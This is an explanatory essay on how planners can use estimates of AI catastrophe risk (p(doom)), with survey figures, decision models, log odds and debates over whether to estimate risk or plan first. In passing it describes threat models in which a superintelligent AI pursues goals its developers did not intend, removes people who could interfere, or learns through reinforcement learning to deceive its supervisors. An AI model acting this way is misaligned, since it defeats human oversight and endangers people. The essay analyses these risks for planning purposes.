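# What to do under a high estimate of AI catastrophe risk, and whether strategy should come before or after the estimate

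## What a high estimate of AI catastrophe risk tells a planner

For decades, AI researchers have argued about whether the technology could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Many of them now estimate the probability, and some of their estimates are high. A high estimate alone doesn't determine whether someone should work on technical safety, campaign for a ban, prepare for accidents, or carry on as before. People who accept a high estimate also disagree about whether to assess the risk before planning or list the options first.

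The estimate is usually called p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It expresses a belief, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. People disagree about how far to trust such beliefs.

### Why some people think the risk is high

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for a high estimate in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals, so nobody knows exactly what goals a system will have. Natural selection favoured humans who had many children, yet humans invented contraception once they were clever enough. A much smarter AI could likewise pursue its goals in ways its developers never wanted, and for almost any goal it would do better without people who could interfere. Others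 worry more about a gradual handover of power. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people give up more power as AI automates more of the economy. Critics answer that the case for doom has many steps, each of which adds doubt. If five things must all go wrong, and each has a 90% chance of doing so once the earlier ones have, the chance of disaster is 59%.

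### How far apart the estimates are

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists public estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Such numbers are hard to use without knowing the event and time span they refer to, so the table below gives both for each figure.

The oldest row comes from a May 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and published the 44 responses in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). In 2022 he singled out five responses from MIRI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the survey's fourth round.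 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts.

The individual figures at the bottom became public around or after September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives the figures from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives the figure from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

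| Whose estimate | When | Event | Time span or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five MIRI researchers | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended | None | 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 2025 | AI takeover | None | 1–40% |
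| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow / rapid | Median 2% / 10% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Irving | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Williams (as reported) | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

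AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, but the answers were more than 18 months old. The median had been 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in 2023 because of how the questions framed the issue, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, but asked how plausible a danger was rather than how probable. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving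 system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

The MIRI answers predate ChatGPT and come from only five of the 17 MIRI people who received the questions. Bensinger cited them to correct the impression that everyone on the research team gave humanity less than a 5% chance of success, which was true of only two of the five. The median across all 44 respondents was 30%. People who speak out in public aren't a random sample either. Irving and Nanda both appear in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that safety staff are over-represented. Some people who warn of the danger give no figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026)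 quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without a probability.

### What the figures refer to

The rows of the table are not directly comparable, partly because the surveys asked about different events. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, which includes outcomes where everybody lives. One respondent complained that the phrase could describe a wonderful world that might have been even better as well as a destroyed one, and would have given a lower figure for destruction alone. Other surveys used thresholds far below extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and Covid-19 would have met either threshold.

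The period an estimate covers also matters. In the comments under Bensinger's survey, an organiser of a similar survey with 75 respondents reported a median probability of existential catastrophe due to AI of 10% at any time and 5% within fifty years. Half of the median estimate therefore fell more than fifty years away, after most of today's planners will have stopped working.

The assumption about what people will do in the meantime is the easiest to miss and the most important for a planner. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that set a similar condition. The organisers asked the audience about "unimpeded" AI development and got a median in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023, whose question lacked the word.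 The wording may not explain the whole difference, since the audience had chosen to attend and the surveys were more than two years apart. Forecasters can also build a human response into a low number. Some of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to bring in protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Because such a low estimate assumes the rules will exist, it isn't a reason to drop them.

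Definitions explain only part of the spread, though. AI Impacts asked its question about extinction in four different ways in 2023, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. LeCun and Yampolskiy would still give very different estimates if they answered the same question, because they disagree about what is likely to happen.

### A forecast, an attitude and a strategy

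A forecast is a belief about what will happen. An attitude is a way of living with that belief, such as staying motivated or calm. A strategy here means comparing the available actions, their likely effects and their order, and then making a choice.

People easily confuse a high estimate of risk with a strategy. In April 2022 Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy in the title of a post, and some readers concluded that MIRI had given up. Bensinger replied, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke. He wrote that "believing p(doom) is high isn't a strategy", and that a mental framing device isn't really one either. He said it was true that much of MIRI's research leadership thought success very unlikely and made decisions accordingly, but false that MIRI had stopped trying to reduce the risk, required researchers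 to share the attitude, or would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved.

He also pointed out that the pessimism was not new. In 2014, Soares had reportedly put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference that impressed him, then fell again. It was still unclear to outsiders what action to take. One reader asked what other researchers were supposed to do if MIRI thought most of their approaches would fail as well, and Bensinger conceded that a post setting out MIRI's strategy was overdue.

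The wider field also shows a gap between forecast and strategy. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half of the same sample gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, though these totals don't show how the most worried respondents answered. MacAskill, who puts the risk at 1–40%, recommends pushing on many partial measures at once, including ways to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope short of a global ban. They are more pessimistic than MacAskill about the risk, but they also expect much less from partial measures, and p(doom) doesn't measure that second disagreement.

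### Baseline risk and risk under a policy

A planner needs to distinguish, as doctors routinely do, between how likely a bad outcome is and how much each available action would change that likelihood. Suppose a patient learns that her illness, left untreated, has a 60% chance of killing her within five years. She can't choose a treatment from that figure alone. If surgery would cut the risk to 20% and a drug would cut it to 50%, she has a strong reason to consider surgery. If neither would change the risk, she may prefer to avoid surgery and spend the time with her family, even though her diagnosis is the same.

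Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if present policies continue, like the 60% without treatment. Risk under a policy is the probability of catastrophe if somebody carries out a particular policy, like the 20% with surgery. A p(doom) stated without conditions is usually an average over everything the speaker thinks humanity might do, rather than either of these. Someone who expects an even chance of a global slowdown, and who puts the risk at 10% with a slowdown and 70% without one, has a p(doom) of 40%. So does someone who thinks the risk is 40% whatever anyone does, even though the first person thinks a slowdown would cut the risk by 60 percentage points.

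Real answers diverge in this way. Besides his question about AI that fails to do what its deployers intended, Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because of too little technical safety research. His example of enough research was ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. One respondent answered 90% to the question about deployers' intentions but only 20% to the one about research, explaining that such research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 96% and 98%. A funder who knew only that both respondents were extremely pessimistic could not tell whether they would support more technical research.

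Saeri and colleagues come closest to surveying both baseline risk and how much mitigation would reduce it. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, with each expert covering the ones they knew. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" at mitigation. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12%. The ranking by baseline risk did not match the ranking by improvement. Experts thought the concentration of power slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than competitive races between developers (18% against 16.6%), yet they expected mitigation to reduce the risk from concentration of power by about 7 points and the risk from races by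 about 10. The margins of error are too wide to rely on this particular comparison, and the study's design cannot distinguish risks that are easier to reduce from risks that fell further because they started higher. Still, a planner would be wrong to rank problems by baseline risk alone.

### Which to work out first

A planner could estimate the risk first and then plan, as in much of ordinary risk management. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, under which an organisation ranks its risks by likelihood and impact and then divides its effort in proportion to the expected harm. This order makes most sense if there is a threshold of risk at which the best action changes. Saeri and colleagues note that under many risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would count as intolerable and probably trigger compulsory safeguards. If a government's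 choice really depends on such a threshold, it needs an estimate precise enough to show which side of the threshold the risk is on, and early enough to use.

Planning before estimating means listing the actions, asking what each would change, and only then asking how large the risk is, if the answer still matters. The case for this order would be stronger if one action came out best at every plausible level of risk. Another reason for it is that people have trouble giving a meaningful probability before they know which policy it assumes. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages, which adds noise to the comparison. Writing out the policies beforehand would remove some of that noise. A short deadline would also favour planning first if the estimate were slow to arrive and the options took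 years to prepare.

A planner can also alternate between estimating the risk and choosing a strategy. A doctor examines the patient, considers possible treatments, orders the test that would decide between them, and then reconsiders. For AI, a planner might make a rough estimate to see whether the problem deserves attention, list the options, and then study whichever uncertain quantity would decide between the best two. Alternating makes more sense if the evidence changes fast, and the median in AI Impacts' survey doubled between 2023 and 2024. It also makes more sense if the planner can adopt options in stages. It makes less sense for actions that take years of steady commitment, such as building a research field or negotiating a treaty, because each return to the estimate gives people a reason to stop halfway.

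## How much a reduction in risk is worth when the risk is high

Whether a planner starts with the estimate or with the options, she has to decide how much a reduction in risk is worth. A reduction is worth more at higher risk in some cases, but assuming so is badly wrong in others. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes that people often make this assumption.

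An action is worth the change it makes in the probability of survival, multiplied by how much better survival is than catastrophe:

value of an action = (baseline risk − risk under the policy) × value of survival

Suppose one project would cut the risk from 80% to 79%, and another would cut a different risk from 5% to 3%. The second project is worth twice as much, although the first deals with a danger 16 times as likely.

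A high baseline risk leaves more room for improvement, since a 5% risk can fall by at most five percentage points. Some actions also remove a fixed share of whatever risk there is, so they are worth more when the risk is high, as is commonly assumed. For example, a treaty with a one-in-ten chance of stopping all dangerous development takes 1 point off a 10% risk and 9 points off a 90% risk.

It fails for a project that fixes one problem among many. If humanity faces ten separate dangers from AI, each with a 37% chance of proving fatal, the chance of surviving all ten is about 1%. Eliminating one danger raises it only to 1.6%. If there were just two such dangers, eliminating one would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 63%, a gain of 23 percentage points instead of 0.6.

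### Odds and the logistic success curve

Odds are a convenient way to describe this kind of effort. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, so a 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99, and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log odds, goes up by one bit every time the odds double.

If p is the probability of survival and x is the natural logarithm of the odds, then

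p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

On a graph this is an S-shaped line, the logistic success curve. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival, which gives 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A small increase in log odds therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1% or 99%. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds.

| Survival before | Survival after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
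|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky described the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that plans to build trading drones for poor countries. Amber, an investor in the company, asks a security expert called Coral to advise its careless founder. Amber argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that a little advice can't raise the chance that much. She puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1. If her advice made success five times as likely, the odds of failure would still be 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would round to 0.0%. Reaching 10% would take almost 17 doublings of the odds of success. Coral would see more point in helping a project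 that started with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise to 47%.

The curve models how effort turns into success by assuming that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. One way to justify this is to suppose that safety research succeeds if its quality passes some unknown threshold. If the uncertainty about its quality follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, each extra unit of quality multiplies the odds by the same factor. The treaty in the earlier example doesn't behave like this, and nobody has the repeated trials that would show which kinds of AI safety work do.

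### Two cuts of nine points

Percentage points, odds and ratios are easy to confuse when measuring a reduction in risk. A programme that cuts the probability of doom from 10% to 1% and one that cuts it from 99% to 90% both lower it by 9 percentage points, and both lower the odds of doom by a factor of 11. But the first cuts the probability by 90% of its starting value, and the second by only about 9%.

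| | Doom falls from 10% to 1% | Doom falls from 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | From 90% to 99% | From 1% to 10% |
| Gain | 9 points | 9 points |
| Odds of survival | Multiplied by 11 | Multiplied by 11 |
| Probability of survival | Multiplied by 1.1 | Multiplied by 10 |
| Probability of doom | Divided by 10 | Divided by 1.1 |

Cutting the risk of doom from 10% to 1% raises the expected value of the future by a tenth, while cutting it from 99% to 90% raises it tenfold. If survival is worth 100 units and doom is worth nothing, the first cut raises the expected value from 90 units to 99, and the second raises it from 1 to 10. A commenter under the post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* wrote that both cuts increase the expected value tenfold. The commenter seems to have confused a tenfold fall in the risk with a tenfold rise in the chance of survival.

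The commenter's conclusion that the starting point doesn't matter much here still holds despite the mistake, because each cut gains 9 points. In other cases the same mistake would matter much more. Cutting doom from 1% to 0.1% is also a tenfold fall, but it gains only 0.9 points. Raising survival from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold rise, and it gains 0.09 points. A funder should compare the points gained and then ask what each programme costs.

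### Measuring progress in log odds

In his 2022 post on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log odds, partly to motivate people who expect to fail. The unit is also practical, because people who disagree about the total risk can often agree on how much a piece of work helps. For example, if two people are trying to open a combination lock, and one thinks it has three dials while the other thinks it has ten, they can still agree that finding the first digit makes success ten times as likely, a gain of about 3.3 bits.

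The same applies to AI. Suppose a research breakthrough leads an optimist to cut her estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist to cut his from 99% to 98%. Her estimate fell by ten times as many percentage points as his, but they almost agree about the change in odds, since each thinks the odds of survival have slightly more than doubled.

Log odds also make it easier to see how small improvements add up. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, the first doubling of the odds adds about 1 percentage point, but the seventh adds 17. A pessimist who expects other people to supply the remaining doublings therefore has more reason to work on the first than its immediate gain suggests. But Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, or doublings, which would leave the chance of survival low and the gain from each doubling small.

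The main objection to counting bits is that it gives every bit the same weight, even though a bit raises the chance of survival most in the middle of the curve. This can make a large difference to a planner who is unsure where humanity is on the curve, but it makes none to a planner who is certain, because more bits then always mean a higher chance of survival.

Suppose a planner gives 80% credence to a bleak world, where the chance of survival is 1%, and 20% to a hopeful one, where it is 50%. Doubling the odds of survival would raise that chance by 0.98 percentage points in the bleak world and 16.7 in the hopeful one. Weighted by her credences, the gains are 0.78 and 3.33 points, or about 4.1 in total. About 81% of the total comes from the hopeful world, even though she thinks it is only a quarter as likely as the bleak one.

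Suppose she has to choose between two projects. One doubles the odds of survival only if the world is bleak, and the other doubles them only if the world is hopeful. If she averages the bits, the first project scores 0.8 and the second 0.2, so she picks the first. She gives up more than three-quarters of the survival probability she could have gained.

She could still use log odds and avoid the mistake by averaging the probabilities before converting them. Her overall chance of survival starts at 10.8%. The bleak-world project raises it to 11.6% and the hopeful-world project raises it to 14.1%, so the hopeful-world project now correctly ranks higher.

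Maximising average log odds can also mean turning down the better gamble. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But its average log odds correspond to only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the certain 0.5%. She might even refuse to learn whether the situation was bad or very bad, since learning this would amount to taking the coin flip. Defenders of log odds answer that maximising them is a short-term rule. A gambler who expects many more rounds bets only a fraction of her money each time, and someone with a very low chance of survival can likewise collect bits for now, while the long-run aim remains the probability of survival. That is a reasonable defence of log odds as a rule of thumb, but not as a way to choose between projects that help in different worlds.

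A single p(doom) can mislead in a similar way. The planner's overall estimate of doom is 89.2%. If she treated that as her exact place on the curve, she would expect doubling the odds to gain 8.7 points, more than twice the true gain. Her estimate averages two very different situations, and she would not gain 8.7 points in either of them.

### The case for working where things could go either way

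Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks humanity may be near the middle of the logistic success curve and isn't stuck at the bottom. In what he calls "success without dignity", he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on the problem stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks marginal effort is most valuable where events could go many different ways.

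In Karnofsky's story, developers might first find it fairly easy to make roughly human-level AI systems safe, for example by training some systems to look for faults in others and by searching hard for inputs that make them misbehave. They could then use large numbers of safe systems to do further safety research, demonstrate the dangers to governments, or find and fix security holes before a misaligned system exploits them. Karnofsky admits that this relies on luck. AI might advance well past human level before anyone could use the safe systems, but he has seen no reason to put the chance of that above 50%. One of his reasons for hope has weakened since he wrote in 2023, when the leading models had been trained with only a little reinforcement learning. This method rewards a system for its results, which can also mean rewarding it for deceiving its supervisors. Developers now rely on it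 more, as he guessed they would.

Whether Karnofsky is right affects which work looks useful. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to focus on buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. Karnofsky also sees value in ordinary work such as setting standards, improving security and keeping a good reputation with regulators, because he thinks every small improvement helps.

Even a planner who thinks Karnofsky is probably wrong has reason to take his view seriously. In the example with two worlds, the hopeful world accounts for most of the gain from doubling the odds as long as she gives it more than about 5.6% credence. But this assumes her effort multiplies the odds by about the same factor in both worlds. If other people would do the useful work in the hopeful world anyway, she may add much less there. With her original credences, a project aimed at the bleak world would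 have to multiply the odds more than fivefold to match a doubling in the hopeful one. Some projects might do that, and the shape of the curve doesn't rule them out.

### When surviving this century only leads to the next dangerous one

So far the value of survival has stayed fixed while the risk has varied. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk can make survival worth less. If every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one. He makes this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and in a later version, *High risk, low reward* (2023).

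The simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

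f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only 1 point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again worth half a century. Eliminating this century's risk can never be worth more than one century.

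Cutting this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less if the pessimist is right. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, whereas going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in this and every later century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20%. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half a century if the risk is 20%, and five centuries if it is 2%.

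He disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value because of all the people who might live later. He accepts that some efforts to reduce the risk could be worthwhile for people alive today. A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still a great deal, so his result is no reason to ignore a high risk to the present generation.

### If the danger passes

The natural reply is that the risk won't stay high. Humanity may be in what Thorstad, following Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils, after which the risk drops sharply. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so she should spend a lot on getting through. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she may be better off enjoying the time she has.

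If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, and a safe future beyond it is worth S, the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is the small gain within the dangerous period, and the second is the larger gain. The action adds f × r to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity must still get through N − 1 more dangerous centuries before it reaches S. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of present value, for removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

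| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore depends on two assumptions, that the dangerous period is short and that the risk afterwards is very low. When both hold, a high risk can again make work to reduce it more valuable. If the danger lasts one century, the gain from removing a fixed share of the risk rises in proportion to the risk. If it lasts two centuries, the larger part of the gain peaks when the risk is 50% per century and falls at higher levels of risk.

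Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Humanity might grow wiser, but he thinks the familiar signs of progress are far more modest than the change pessimists need. Uniting all nations, for instance, would make the largest of them care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but do little against a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of Earth.

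Readers of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* disputed the model's starting point. One argued that a larger and richer civilisation should be harder to destroy, just as engineers have made aircraft much less likely to fail. Another thought a permanently high risk was at least as surprising as a temporary one, because history suggests the risk used to be low and few known hazards carry a one-in-four chance of death every period. A third replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, and that the answer depends on future technology. Thorstad told the first reader that humanity survives indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling fast enough, and that somebody has to explain why it would.

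For AI the dispute is still open, because Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Nick Bostrom, for example, has suggested that a single power with advanced AI could manage all the other risks. A power that strong might also be impossible to correct. Someone who sees advanced AI as a one-time transition can use the reply if they also believe that a world which gets through it will stay safe for a very long time. A p(doom) doesn't include that separate prediction.

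### Whether one person's effort can matter

Even if a reduction in risk would be very valuable, one person may have almost no chance of achieving it. Critics sometimes compare work on AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you a vast reward in return for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that, on a simple calculation, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Supporters of AI safety often answer that the comparison fails because p(doom) is high.

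Elliott Thornley rejects that answer in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that the stranger can do it, but he points out that ten bajillion people are affected and that the chance of hell is 50%. The 50% is no reason to pay, because the decision should depend on the probability that your payment makes the difference, which remains minute.

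Thornley nevertheless thinks AI safety passes the test. He argues that the situation is still open and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Many people could therefore get a message to someone powerful, but such a message may rarely change a decision. Thornley's only estimate of the chance that it would is "far better than one in a bajillion".

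One reader replied that people usually cite a high p(doom) when discussing what a government or society should do. Society as a whole can plausibly prevent a catastrophe, so the missing step in the argument is safe to assume. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly seen the argument used to reassure individuals wondering whether to work on AI safety, and for them the step is much more doubtful.

Another reader pointed out that small contributions can add up. If a huge number of people could certainly fix the coin by each handing over a wallet, it would be absurd for each of them to refuse. Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or an average of one in a million each. With about eight billion people alive, each person's average contribution is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born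 later.

People also already act on probabilities as small as one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of that size, and it gives pilots as an example. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, and a single training session or pre-flight briefing prevents only a tiny fraction of a crash, yet most people admire pilots who prepare carefully. The comparison helps the case for AI safety work only if the contribution really is about one in a million. The benefit of pilot training can be estimated from millions of flights a year, but AI safety has no similar data.

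An individual also has to consider the chance of doing harm. The stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, but work on AI safety can make a catastrophe more likely, and people in the field disagree about which projects do. The individual therefore has to estimate a project's net benefit, which is its chance of preventing a catastrophe minus its chance of causing one. If those chances are three in a million and two in a million, the net benefit is one in a million, and a small error in either estimate could make it negative.

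## The case for estimating the risk first

The main reason to estimate the risk before making a plan is that some actions reduce danger at one level of risk and increase it at another. A planner who doesn't know the risk can't tell whether such an action would help.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to race its rivals to build very advanced AI. Racing would lower the chance that a rival disastrously misuses such a system by 10 percentage points, but it would raise the chance of an equally bad accident by half. If the accident risk starts at 4%, racing adds 2 points to it, and the country comes out 8 points ahead. If the accident risk starts at 60%, racing adds 30 points, and the country comes out 20 points behind. Racing does more harm than good if the starting accident risk is above 20%.

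Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on prioritization, made this argument in a comment under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. Mo Putera's later forum question, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, identifies him as the commenter. Shulman wrote that he would rather have robust, broadly credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it. Such estimates would help set budgets for different causes and would affect how long companies delay a release for safety testing. They would also help decide whether to race, which depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of somebody else's AI. Shulman wanted estimates that companies and governments would believe, so even a careful private estimate by one person would not be enough.

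Harsimony, who wrote the original post, thinks a risk above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk. Harsimony expects much the same projects to be worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 99%, and challenged readers to name a project they would fund at 90–99% but rule out at 1–10%.

### Three policies and two thresholds

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and let p be the baseline risk. A government can continue as before, require safeguards, or halt AI development. Continuing sacrifices nothing and leaves the risk at p, so the expected loss is 100p. Safeguards sacrifice 3 units and cut the risk by 40%, so the expected loss is 3 + 60p. A halt sacrifices 15 units, mostly in benefits that AI would have brought, and cuts the risk by 80%, so the expected loss is 15 + 20p.

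| Baseline risk | Loss if it continues | Loss with safeguards | Loss with a halt | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4.2 | 15.4 | Continue |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 17 | Safeguards |
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 19 | Safeguards |
| 40% | 40 | 27 | 23 | Halt |
| 80% | 80 | 51 | 31 | Halt |
| 90% | 90 | 57 | 33 | Halt |

This example has two decision thresholds, at 7.5% and 30%. Below 7.5%, safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent. Above 30%, the extra protection from a halt is worth more than the extra 12 units it costs.

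The thresholds also depend on the costs. If a halt cost 30 units instead of 15, it would be better than safeguards only if the baseline risk were above 67.5%. A planner who knew the baseline risk exactly but had no idea what a halt would cost still couldn't choose between the two. Estimating the risk first therefore works only for someone who already knows roughly what the options are and what each would do.

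### What an estimate is worth

Suppose the planner thinks the baseline risk is equally likely to be 2% or 80%, which averages to 41%. At that average, continuing loses 41 units, safeguards lose 27.6 and a halt loses 23.2, so she should choose the halt if she has to choose now.

If she could learn the true risk first, she would continue at 2% and lose 2 units, or halt at 80% and lose 31. Before she knows the answer, her expected loss is halfway between the two, or 16.5. Learning the risk is therefore worth 23.2 − 16.5 = 6.7 units. Economists call this the value of information:

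value of information = expected loss of the best choice made now − expected loss if she learns p before choosing

All the gain comes from the case where the risk turns out to be 2%, because she then avoids a needless halt. The 6.7 units are more than twice what she would give up for the safeguards. To gain as much another way, she would need a project that cut the average baseline risk from 41% to 22.5%. Shulman's preference for good estimates over a large reduction in risk makes sense in a situation like this.

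But if she thinks the risk is either 40% or 90%, learning which is correct wouldn't change her choice, because a halt is the best policy at both.

Real studies can also be wrong. If a study would give the planner who is torn between 2% and 80% the right answer four times out of five, she would still put the average risk at 17.6% after a reassuring result, so she would choose safeguards rather than carry on as before. The study would be worth about 2.5 units, a little over a third of what certainty would be worth. If it were right less than about 64% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave the average above 30% and she would halt anyway. This is a serious problem for AI risk because nobody can check how often such estimates are right.

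### How coarse the estimate can be

In this example, harsimony is right about everyone whose plausible range lies entirely above 30%. A halt would be the best policy at both Irving's estimate of about 50% and Williams's 70%, so the two could agree on it without settling their difference. But the range from 1% to 99% contains both thresholds, and a planner who knew only that the risk was in that range would not know which of the three policies was best.

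harsimony and Shulman disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. harsimony was thinking about how to fund safety projects, and wanted to fund all of them, with more money for the more promising. If every project helps at least a little at any level of risk, a better estimate of the risk changes few grants. One commenter compared humanity to a driver whose brakes have failed on a steep road towards a cliff. The driver needs to know how much time is left, but has to try to stop the car whatever the odds of surviving the fall. Shulman was thinking of people who can also speed up AI development, such as a company choosing a release date or a government deciding whether to race.

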